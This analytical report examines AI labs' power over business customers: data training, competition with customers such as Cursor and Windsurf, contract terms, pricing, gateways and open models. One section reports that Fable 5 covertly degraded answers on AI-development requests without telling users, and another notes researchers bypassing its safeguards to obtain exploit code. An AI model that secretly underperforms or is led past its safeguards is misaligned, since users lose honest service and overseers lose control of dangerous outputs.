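Sending is the easiest step for a customer to check. The bank can record the traffic leaving its computers and compare the amount with what the task needs, although encryption may make the contents hard to read.

Storage is harder to check. Customers with Microsoft's approval to switch off storage for abuse monitoring can confirm the change in their account, where an entry called "ContentLogging" should read "false". This can reveal an honest mistake, such as a setting that someone forgot to change, but not deliberate deception, because the provider's own software reports the value.

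It can also be unclear whether a customer has given permission. On Google's forum, a user named msamo asked how customers could tell whether they had ever allowed Google to train on their data, and whether any setting showed it. Any bank that relies on such a clause should be able to tell whether it has given permission.

Customers have limited rights to audit OpenAI. On request, OpenAI gives them an independent auditor's report on its security. Since January 2026, a customer has also been able to ask for an inspection once a year, at its own expense, where data protection law requires OpenAI to allow one (OpenAI (2025)). But the inspection concerns personal data, so it might cover a borrower's name and leave out the lending rules. Where the law permits, OpenAI can offer a summary of its existing audits instead. The inspection results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer can't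 publish a reassuring result or easily warn others about a problem.

The bank could test for itself whether the provider trains on its prompts. It might put an invented lending rule with a random eight-digit number into its prompts, wait for a new model, and ask the model about the rule. If the model produced the number, that would be strong evidence of training, since the chance of guessing it is one in 100 million. If the model didn't, the bank would learn very little, because models rarely memorise something they have seen only a few times. Suppose the bank starts out 10% sure that the provider trains on its prompts and thinks such training would reveal the number one time in 20. A negative result should lower its estimate only to about 9.5%.

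A less exact resemblance is weaker evidence. If a competitor gets an answer that sounds like the bank's rules, the model may have generated it from textbook material. OpenAI has also warned in its contracts since at least 2023 that different users may receive similar answers.

Providers hold most of the relevant records, so the public would probably learn of a serious breach through an employee, a regulator or a lawsuit. The FTC's staff have warned that a company that breaks a promise not to train on customers' data may have to delete the resulting models. Lawsuits are less likely to make a breach public, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard agreements both send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private.

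## Do AI labs compete with their customers, and how do they choose where?

AI labs openly compete with some of their customers. Anthropic sells tools for coding, legal work, finance and design, all areas where other companies had already built products, often on Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Google have made similar moves. Mensch went further, claiming that some labs use what they see of their most successful customers' businesses to compete with them. Nobody has published evidence that labs do this, and the best-known cases can be explained without it.

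### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Cursor built its coding tool largely on Anthropic's models and became one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm CB Insights that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares. So Mohiuddin was right that Claude Code didn't put Cursor out of business.

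A reporter asked Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, how the company thought about competing with its API customers. He called it a "delicate question for all of the labs", according to *AI Neutrality*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026).

In October 2023, OpenAI's startup fund led an $8 million funding round in Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. OpenAI now sells its own coding agent, Codex. It updated Codex in early February 2026, shortly before launching Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and supervise AI agents. Google sells two coding tools, Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity.

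Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) wrote in May, in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, that SpaceX, which owns xAI, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. They warned that Cursor would then have a reason to favour xAI's models over the others it offers.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf sold a coding tool much like Cursor's, and by April 2025 its annual recurring revenue had reached $100 million. That month the press reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May it reported that the two companies had agreed on a deal.

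When Anthropic released Claude 4 later in May, Windsurf did not get direct access. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin, another coding product, seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar (2025). In early June, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would also cut almost all of Windsurf's direct access to the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

The Vanderbilt paper and news reports from the time date the notice of the cutoff to June 2025. Brookings cites that paper for the episode but dates the cutoff to April, which is when the takeover talks became public.

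Windsurf complained that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many other companies too. Windsurf withdrew the Claude models from free and trial users, let others connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that Anthropic had cut Windsurf's access mainly because of reports that OpenAI was taking it over. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

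Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which would explain why Anthropic had to ration Claude but not why Windsurf in particular went without.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff and to use its technology. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. By November Windsurf was offering Claude again, and its default model was based on Claude.

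Anthropic may have cut off Windsurf to keep Claude away from OpenAI, or to weaken a competitor of Claude Code. Cursor also competed with Claude Code but kept its access, and Claude returned to Windsurf after the deal collapsed, which suggests that OpenAI was the deciding factor. However, Cursor was also the larger customer, which may have protected it. The case shows that a lab will cut off a paying customer for competitive reasons, but it is weaker evidence that a lab will do so merely because the customer's product competes with its own.

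It is no evidence at all that Anthropic used Windsurf's data. The trigger was a takeover that anyone could read about in the news.

Anthropic has since cut off other companies. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used the models to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Both companies make competing models, so these cases resemble Anthropic's concern about OpenAI owning Windsurf more than a move against a company that builds applications.

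### Law, finance and design

In February 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins that automate routine, document-heavy legal and financial tasks in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell professional information and software to law firms, fell significantly after the announcement.

Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted. It argued that most law firms and financial companies won't build their own critical software with Anthropic's tools, and will still want an outside supplier to check and maintain what they use. That seems right, at least for the short term. A company's share price can fall because investors expect it to earn less, even if it hasn't lost any customers.

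A lab can also favor one customer over another without launching a product. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, a legal AI company that has used OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to give Harvey faster service or earlier access than it gives other legal startups that buy the same models. Ramzanali and Rajan point out this incentive but don't report that OpenAI has acted on it.

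Anthropic launched Claude Design in April 2026, competing with the design software company Figma. Figma had built Claude into its product Figma Make a year earlier, so Anthropic was again competing with a company that had helped show what Claude could do.

### The money in applications

Labs have a strong financial reason to sell applications. A lab spends a fortune on training a model before it sells a single token, and it has to recover that money from the margin on each token:

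tokens needed = fixed cost / (price − cost of serving)

Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on a model and makes $4 on every million tokens. It has to sell 500 trillion tokens to break even. If the next model costs $4 billion and competition has cut the margin to $1, it has to sell 4,000 trillion, or eight times as many.

A lab can protect itself from falling token prices by selling its own application. Say a programmer pays $100 a month for a coding tool, and the toolmaker spends $60 of it on tokens that cost the lab $30 to produce. The lab earns $30. If the lab sold its own tool at the same price, it would earn $70, minus the cost of developing and marketing the tool. If competition then pushed the price of those tokens down to $40, the lab would earn only $10 from the toolmaker but still $70 from its own tool, before those costs.

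Brookings cites a Bloomberg estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon would spend $610 billion on capital investment in 2026, about three times as much as two years earlier. It also quotes Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, who wrote that AI developers "need application-layer revenue to justify the capital expenditure".

Models are further from being a commodity than people who make this argument usually assume. Ecosia left Mistral because it thought the company's models were a year behind, and many businesses badly wanted Fable 5 despite retention rules they disliked. But labs still have a motive to compete with their customers as long as competition shrinks the margin on tokens faster than the margin on finished products.

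A lab that enters its customers' markets also risks losing those customers. That gives it a reason to choose a few large markets over many small ones, and coding, law and finance are all large. The financial motive explains why labs would want to sell coding tools or legal software, but not how they found out that those markets were worth entering.

### Clauses against competing

Anthropic's commercial terms allow customers to use Claude in products they sell to others, but forbid them to "access the Services to build a competing product or service" without Anthropic's express approval. These two clauses can conflict once Anthropic launches a product similar to a customer's. For example, if a software company started building credit-analysis software on Claude in March and Anthropic announced a credit tool in April, the company would then be breaking the contract on a literal reading.

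Brookings reads the clause this way and thinks Anthropic could use it against coding, legal or financial applications. Anthropic evidently doesn't apply it that strictly, since Cursor has been able to keep using Claude. But a start-up that relies on Anthropic not enforcing the clause strictly is less secure than one with a contractual right.

OpenAI's restriction is narrower. Under an older version of its *Business Terms*, customers may not use its models' answers to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. They may use the answers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and to train models that sort or classify data if they don't distribute those models. The 2025 agreement also bans developing competing models. A company can therefore build a coding tool on GPT and sell it against Codex, but it can't use GPT's answers to train a rival to GPT. Google's restriction, as Brookings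 quotes it, also concerns competing models.

Anthropic can enforce its clause quickly. It can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the clause, and only has to make "reasonable efforts" to give written notice. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Windsurf got less than a week's notice, although it may have had a different contract, and Anthropic withdrew capacity without necessarily ending the agreement.

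None of this runs the other way. Anthropic's terms contain no promise to stay out of its customers' markets.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic briefly went further than enforcing a contract. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model had safeguards that deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a 319-page safety document.

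Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage. The limits applied to work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. For requests about hacking or biology, Fable 5 openly handed the user over to a weaker model, but here it would go on answering, only less well. The system card mentioned several ways to achieve this:

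- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- adding "steering vectors", numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction
- training a small set of weights to alter its behaviour

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it introduced them because recent models had become able to speed up their own development. It added that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and that technical limits would avoid helping those most willing to break those terms.

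Researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the suspicion that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company changed the policy within about a day. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible to users, who would see when a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

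Anthropic gave practical reasons for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so engineers need time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it catches fewer innocent requests. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the new openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

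A lab worried about dangerous AI and a lab worried about competitors could both have adopted this rule, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, suggested a way to tell the two motives apart. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he argued that if the aim were to slow AI's self-improvement, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Anthropic made no such commitment. It could reply that it takes more care than most labs, but any of its competitors could make the same claim.

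Customers would have struggled to detect the weakening on their own, partly because they had no access to the full version. Even with access, they would have needed to run about 80 tasks on each version to have a good chance of noticing a drop in success rate from 80% to 60% on a type of task.

The episode is also relevant to Mensch's charge about information, because Anthropic's software had to read requests and identify people who might be building competing AI in order to apply the limits. This is a documented case of a provider using what customers typed to hold back possible competitors. But Anthropic was protecting its existing market for models, and nothing suggests that it used those requests to choose a new market or single out its most successful customers.

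### How a lab might choose its targets

The Next Web noted that Mensch offered no evidence for his claim about targets. Other prominent people have made similar charges, but repetition doesn't make the claim better supported. Nolan reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called Karp "exactly right" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic formed a duopoly that left businesses with too little control over their data.

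Even writers who take the danger seriously do not say that it has happened. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that labs have strong incentives to absorb their customers' knowledge and then compete with them, but call it "unclear" whether any lab does so. Ramzanali and Rajan list copycat products based on customer data among the problems that "could emerge". The Information, a technology news site, concluded in July that the real threat was subtler than the accusations, pointing to high-level usage data and the chats that customers voluntarily share with AI companies.

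Coding is the best case to examine because several labs entered the market, and one of the leading products already there ran largely on Claude. At least five explanations are consistent with the labs' decision to enter.

| What guided the lab | Why it fits coding | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Public success | GitHub Copilot had been on sale since 2022 | The lab enters markets only after sales figures become public |
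| Total demand | Programmers were among the heaviest users of Claude | The lab follows growth in a type of task, whichever customer leads |
| Its own work | Labs employ many programmers, and Claude Code began as an internal tool | Staff use the product for months before anyone decides to sell it |
| What its models do well | Software can test code automatically, which makes training easier | Launches follow jumps in ability, even where no customer has succeeded |
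| One customer's information | Cursor ran largely on Claude | The lab copies its own customers more than other labs' customers, or copies something it could have learned only from their use |

The first four are enough to explain Claude Code. Anthropic employed programmers, knew that its models wrote good code and could see that Copilot was selling. It would probably have built a coding tool even if Cursor had never sent it a prompt. OpenAI and Google built coding tools too, although most of Cursor's business went to Anthropic.

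Comparing labs is a promising test more generally, but a convincing study would need far more cases than the industry has produced so far. Suppose there are 20 start-ups with similar published revenue, ten built on Anthropic's models and ten on OpenAI's. If Anthropic launched products against eight of them, and six of those were its own customers, the result could still be chance. A lab choosing eight targets at random would pick at least six of its own customers about 8% of the time. A lopsided result could also have an innocent cause, because start-ups choose the model that is best at their task and the lab launches products for the tasks its model does best.

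Timing could also help. Suppose a start-up's use of tokens triples in March, nobody outside learns of its success until September, and the lab starts work on a rival in June. Published figures can't explain the lab's decision, though total demand might. In a small market, total demand can be hard to separate from one customer's usage. If one company sends 90% of all requests for crop-insurance assessments, the total mostly reflects that company's business.

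Copying an odd detail would be stronger evidence. A start-up's hidden instructions might tell the model to check a borrower's debts in an unusual order because of a mishap with an early client. If the lab's product did the same, it would be hard to believe that was a coincidence. A planning memo that cites the customer's usage would be stronger still, as would an access log showing that the product team opened the customer's records just before the project began. Like evidence of secret training, documents like these would probably come out only through an employee or an investigation, as happened at Amazon.

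### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon competes with outside sellers in its own marketplace. *Competing with complementors* (2018), by the economists Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, examines how Amazon chose what to sell. Zhu and Liu recorded more than 160,000 products in 22 subcategories that outside sellers offered and Amazon did not, then checked ten months later which ones Amazon had started to sell.

Amazon had started selling about 3% of the products itself. It was more likely to choose successful products, such as those with high sales and good ratings, and less likely to choose products that took sellers a lot of effort to grow. After Amazon entered, demand for the products rose and shipping became cheaper, but the affected sellers tended to hold back from expanding on Amazon.

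This is close to what Mensch describes, a platform going after its most successful customers. It also gives some support to Mohiuddin, who said that a lab's products can enlarge a market. But Zhu and Liu found the pattern using information on Amazon's public pages, and Amazon's managers could have done the same. Even thousands of cases of a platform entering successful markets therefore don't show that it used private data to find them.

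In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Amazon staff had used private data about individual sellers to develop own-brand products. Amazon said this would break its rules. Later that year the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon fed non-public seller data into automated systems that guided its retail decisions.

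Amazon disputed this but offered commitments, including a promise not to use non-public data about sellers to compete with them. The Commission made the commitments binding in December 2022 and closed the case without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law. Dinneen and Vagle see the affair as a small-scale version of what they fear from AI labs.

The comparison with Amazon is imperfect. Amazon sees the price and quantity of everything a seller sells, and can often order the same product from a factory. An AI lab doesn't see its customers' revenue and has to build its own software. But it may see how a customer's product works, because prompts can show this, and Amazon can't see that about its sellers' products.

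The EU already had a similar ban in its Digital Markets Act, which came into force in November 2022. Companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" may not use non-public data from business users of the designated services to compete with them. The ban doesn't cover AI models as such, because the Commission left AI services off the Act's list of covered services. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that by May 2026 it had decided not to extend the Act to generative AI. Google and Microsoft are gatekeepers for other services, including Google's search engine and Microsoft's Windows, but that doesn't protect what customers send to their AI models. Cloud computing is on the list, so the ban could apply to a cloud company that hosts AI models if the Commission designated its cloud service. It would still bind only the cloud company, not a separate lab whose model it hosts.

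### A rule against discrimination

American law offers customers little help. Even a monopolist may usually refuse to deal with a competitor. Dinneen and Vagle write that a customer that fears copying has a further problem, because the two companies aren't competitors in the customer's market until the lab enters it, and courts tend to welcome an additional competitor. Trade-secret law requires the customer to identify a particular secret, but much of the value in a year of prompts is spread across millions of ordinary words.

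Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law modelled on the rules that once made telephone companies serve all callers alike. A lab that sells access to a model could not unreasonably discriminate between customers in similar situations on price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It would have to treat its own applications, and those it has invested in, like everyone else's. It could still charge more for faster service and refuse customers for security or legal reasons. Their draft would also ban fees for switching to another model, and separately bar labs from using non-public information from a customer's application to compete with it.

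The authors' rule might not have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, although they say it would have. Anthropic would have argued that a company about to belong to OpenAI was not in a similar situation to Cursor, and a court might have agreed. The rule would apply more clearly if a lab slowed down every coding tool except its own.

The clause on information addresses Mensch's charge directly, but it would be hard to enforce. A start-up would have to show where the lab's idea came from, and the draft doesn't require labs to record how their product teams use customer data. Dinneen and Vagle favour outside audits and a legal duty not to misuse what a lab learns from serving a customer. American telephone companies already have a similar duty. They need a customer's consent before they use what they learn from carrying that customer's calls to market other services. Both also worry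 about acting too early, because customers may benefit when a lab enters a market with a better product.

Companies can restrict the use of their data by contract without waiting for a law. Dinneen and Vagle recommend listing the few things a provider may do with customer data and forbidding everything else. This leaves less room than a ban on "training" for argument about whether a provider may use the data to write tests or improve a classifier. But a small start-up can't make Anthropic sign such a contract.

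The main objection to regulation is that customers can switch. Brookings notes that if Anthropic cuts off a coding company, that company can go to OpenAI or Google, or use an open model from China. Windsurf was promoting Gemini within days, but it also lost some frustrated users to competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that even a few months without the best model can do lasting damage in such a fast-moving market. Brookings accepts that exclusion might not work today but still wants a rule. This is partly because three labs controlled almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025, and all three restrict competing uses of their models.

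If a lab withholds its model, switching to another lab is a reasonable response as long as the other lab's model is nearly as good. Switching does little about copying, because a lab that has already imitated a start-up's product still has what it learned when the start-up leaves.

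## How much power does a provider have over a business that depends on it?

Mensch's claim that providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers is more about dependence than data. A provider has leverage when it can raise its price or worsen its terms and the customer is still better off staying than leaving. The evidence from 2026 supports a weaker claim than Mensch's, that a provider can impose higher prices or worse terms on its heaviest users for a while, but most businesses have alternatives.

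A rough measure of leverage is what the customer would lose by refusing the new terms:

loss from refusing = cost of moving + yearly shortfall × years

The shortfall is how much less the customer would get each year from the best alternative. Suppose moving to another model would cost the bank €1.5 million, the shortfall is €500,000 a year, and the new terms would last two years. Refusing those terms would cost the bank €2.5 million over the two years, so the provider could add up to €1.25 million a year to its bill before leaving made sense. If the bank had prepared and could move for €300,000, that limit would fall to €650,000 a year. If the alternative were also just as good, the limit would be €150,000 a year.

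A provider can also depend on its largest customers. In August 2025, VentureBeat's sources suggested that Cursor and GitHub Copilot alone brought in $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion revenue, according to *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026). Customers of that size can bargain in a way that a single bank can't, though Anthropic probably needs them less now that it sells so much directly to businesses.

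### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers, disagreed with the order and said that its other models would stay available.

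The order was an export control, a rule the US government normally uses to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the government had never before used one to take a commercial AI product off the market.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit.

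On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait a little longer, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The restored service included a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. A business that had tested Fable 5 on its code in early June would have had to test it again.

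Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government on 23 June to have the order set aside. It did not sue Anthropic. Legion is American, but the order applied directly to some of its developers because they are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed in its complaint a "contractual right and license" to Fable 5 and called the model "integral to building and operating" its platform. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

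"Integral" is a strong word for a model that had been on general sale for three days. Legion could still use Opus 4.8, or a competitor's model, while it waited. Its complaint is better evidence of how quickly a company can come to feel dependent than of how much Legion lost.

The suspension is also poor evidence of Anthropic's leverage, since Anthropic opposed it and gained nothing from it. Windsurf is better evidence because it lost Claude by Anthropic's own decision. The events of June showed that a business renting a model also takes on the provider's political risks. In *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (Goldman, 2026), Florian Douetteau, who runs the AI company Dataiku, describes a chief information officer who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be gone by Monday. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend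 on one model. It also suggested that global firms might one day have to decide by citizenship which lawyers can use which tools.

### Paying by the token

Providers do control their prices. In August 2025, a seat on Anthropic's Enterprise plan included enough use for a typical working day. Anthropic later switched to charging $20 a month per seat, plus API prices for everything the employee uses. It dated the change to November 2025, but existing customers have been learning of it as their contracts come up for renewal. OpenAI began charging for Codex by the token on 2 April 2026 and extended this to existing Enterprise customers on 23 April.

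Willison calculated that 30 days of his own coding would have cost about $1,200 for Claude Code and $980 for Codex at API prices. He had paid $200 for the two personal subscriptions. He found that big companies didn't get similar discounts, though he had assumed they did.

He is a heavier user than most. In April, Anthropic raised its estimate of what Claude Code costs a business from $6 to $13 per developer per active day, according to Srivastava's *Best LLM Gateways In 2026*. At the higher figure, a business with 100 developers, each active 20 days a month, would pay $26,000 a month.

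Some companies still spent more on AI than they expected. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Goldman cites a survey in which 62% of organisations said that an unexpected AI expense had changed a business decision in the past year, and a third of those had imposed an emergency spending freeze.

A bill can grow because the price rises or because people use more, and only a price rise has much to do with the provider's leverage. Both happened. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. But Uber had set its budget in 2025, before coding agents became good enough for its engineers to use them all day. Willison thinks most of the alarm over bills is a sign that customers have found something worth paying for.

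Customers tend to sign for a year, which gives providers some power over them until renewal. This affects the heaviest spenders most. Akka's *15 Techniques to lower the cost of AI* reproduces a chart by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which the top 1% of businesses spent about $7,500 per employee per month on AI by July 2026. The median business spent about $12, so doubling the price would hardly matter to it.

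The increases didn't last, either. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a service that passes customers' requests to many labs' models. The average price per token on that service rose almost 20% in May and levelled off in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). In August it fell by 23.2%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Part of that fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, but Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) also attributes it to price cuts by frontier labs trying to win back business. The labs would not have needed those cuts if their customers had been unable to switch.

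### What builds up around a model

Leaving gets harder the longer a business stays. After a year with one provider's assistant, the bank has accumulated much more than a subscription:

| What has built up | Why it is hard to move | Does an open protocol help? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: the assistant's notes on how each officer works and what was decided before | The provider stores the notes in its own format | Only if the bank keeps the notes in its own systems |
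| Connectors: software that lets the assistant read loan files or the calendar | The bank wrote them for one provider's product | Yes, other products can use the same connectors |
| Tuned workflows: instructions and checks that staff have adjusted until they work | Wording that suits one model may fail with another | No, the bank has to test them again |

The most important open protocol here is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic itself published in 2024. The bank puts a small program, called an MCP server, in front of each internal system. The server gives any AI application that connects to it a list of actions, such as "find a loan file by client name", along with the inputs each one requires. The application passes the list to the model, which picks an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result.

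Connecting three AI applications to 40 internal systems could require 3 × 40 = 120 separate connectors without a shared protocol. If they share a protocol, each application and system needs to support it only once, which takes 3 + 40 = 43 implementations.

The workflows are the hardest part to move. If the bank has 200 of them, and a person needs two days to check and adjust each one for a new model, moving them takes 400 days of work. If the bank has written automatic tests, software can check all 200 overnight, and if 30 fail, staff have 60 days of work.

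The bank bears part of that cost even if it stays, because providers retire old models. When they do, the bank has to test its workflows on a new version, and it could test a competitor's model at the same time for little extra. Lock-in is therefore weaker than the full cost of moving suggests. Many organisations put this work off, though. Sobolik notes in *Efficient multi-provider agent environments with AI gateways* that they often keep older models running despite frequent new releases.

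### A request through Coinbase's gateway

A gateway is software that stands between a company's own programs and all the models they use. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, has described its gateway in unusual detail, partly in a Coinbase job listing. It offers more than 60 models through one API, including open-weight models on Coinbase's own servers. When a programmer asks a coding agent to review some code, the request probably goes through these steps, though Coinbase hasn't published their exact order:

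1. The agent sends the request to the gateway's address instead of a provider's. This is a small change. With the open-source gateway from Mozilla AI, a user of Claude Code sets a new address, a new key and a model name.
2. The gateway checks who is asking and whether they are within their quota, and removes personal data from the text.
3. It chooses a model according to the task, the price and how much earlier work it can reuse from a cache. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reports that better caching raised the share of successful look-ups from 5% to 60%.
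4. Unless the programmer has picked another model, the default is one of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7.
5. The gateway translates the request into the format that the chosen model expects. Coinbase's programs can all use one format, OpenAI's, according to a case study by ZenML.
6. If the model fails or takes too long, the gateway sends the request to the next one on a list.
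7. It records the cost, charges it to the right team and returns the answer.

Coinbase adopted this design largely to save money, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, credits the changes with roughly halving its AI bill. The sixth step also reduces a provider's leverage. On Vercel's gateway, about 3.5% of requests succeed only because of a fallback. If the bank had listed Fable 5 first and Opus 4.8 second on 12 June, the loan officers might not have noticed the suspension until the summaries got a little worse.

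Coinbase protects its context in the same way. It manages its agents' memories and instructions on its own platform, and any agent can search its knowledge bases over MCP. Coinbase would therefore leave very little of value behind if it stopped using a provider.

A gateway still takes work, because someone has to update it whenever a provider changes its API, and it adds a step to every request. Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, told Goldman that companies would find the problem harder than they expect, though he has an interest in saying so because OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through one gateway. A company that rents a gateway also takes on a new supplier that handles all its prompts and could be sold to another company. The payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

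### How easily customers move

A fallback is only useful if the second model is good enough. *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, by Mathur, Zhou and colleagues at Databricks, reports that 33 new models came out in 2026 and that models fell into tiers of similar ability on Databricks' own code. Databricks sells a router, so it benefits if customers treat models as interchangeable. But customers' behaviour on Vercel's gateway also suggests that they can switch between models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had under 1% of tokens there in April and was second only to Anthropic by July.

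Anthropic still received 64% of all spending on Vercel's gateway, however, even though nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 there cut back in August. More of those teams moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model. Lock-in can't easily explain this, because these customers could switch by changing a setting. They seem to have thought Anthropic's models were worth the money.

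Vercel's customers already have a gateway, so they can switch providers more easily than most businesses. Ramp, which handles business expenses, found that only 6.1% of its customers that spent money on AI paid for a platform serving open models in July, according to Fortune (2026). That figure leaves out companies that run open models on their own servers or switch between closed ones. Even so, many businesses probably have no second model ready.

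Customers can also push back without leaving. Objections from banks and other large customers acting together helped to change Anthropic's retention rule. A small software company facing a new price can only threaten to leave, and the credibility of that threat depends on how well it has prepared to switch providers.

### What a downloaded model does not guarantee

Open weights completely remove one kind of leverage a provider has. Once the bank has downloaded a model and runs it on its own servers, the provider can't switch off that copy, raise its price per token or retire it.

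But the bank has a claim only to that copy. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which doesn't oblige the company to publish the next version, or to publish it on the same terms. Mistral itself has used different licences for different models.

Mensch conceded this weakness, at least in part, in a column for Le Monde in October 2026. According to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, he called it "a fundamental error" to think that Europe should build applications and let other countries pay for frontier models because "open models created by others will suffice". In July he had told businesses that open models would put AI in their hands, but by October he was arguing that Europe also needs to make the models. That is a reason to support Mistral, but a bank can't make those models for itself.

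He also pointed out that the owners of closed models can raise prices, retire versions or cut off access without notice, and gave June's suspension as his example. Politics can affect open models too. The US government put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, as 观察者网's *又一美国科技巨头，悄然转向中国大模型* (2026) reports. The list restricts exports to a company but doesn't by itself stop Americans from running the company's published models, so Coinbase can keep using GLM 5.2. But it can make it harder for Zhipu to get the American technology it might want to train a successor.

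A downloaded model therefore gives a business time to find a replacement, whereas Fable 5's customers had no notice. Suppose the bank's supplier stops publishing weights. Keeping the old model costs the bank nothing in the first month, €20,000 in the second, €40,000 in the third and so on, as newer models improve. After six months the total reaches €300,000, which is what moving costs a bank that has prepared. The bank can therefore spend up to six months looking for a replacement before waiting costs more than moving.

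## How well do open models serve a business, and at what cost?

An open model can beat the best closed models on narrow tasks that a company's own experts have trained it to do, and it can cost far less to run. Closed models are still much better at some long tasks that a model has to carry out alone. A company using an open model also has to pay for machines and engineers out of its savings, so Mensch's advice suits companies that spend heavily on AI much better than those that don't.

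### Bridgewater's six tasks

The best evidence for the training flywheel is an experiment by the hedge fund Bridgewater. Its researchers used Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, and reported the results in June 2026 in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*.

They wanted software that could sort the documents that reach an investor every day. It had to:

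- decide whether a news article matters to a senior investor
- decide whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going
- decide whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question
- tell research that only repeats boilerplate from research with new analysis, and find the last page of the new part
- find where the boilerplate starts in a document
- find where it starts in an email

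Investors find these tasks easy but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, an article about shares falling after Donald Trump threatened China with tariffs was useful to them, but one about his claim to Greenland was not.

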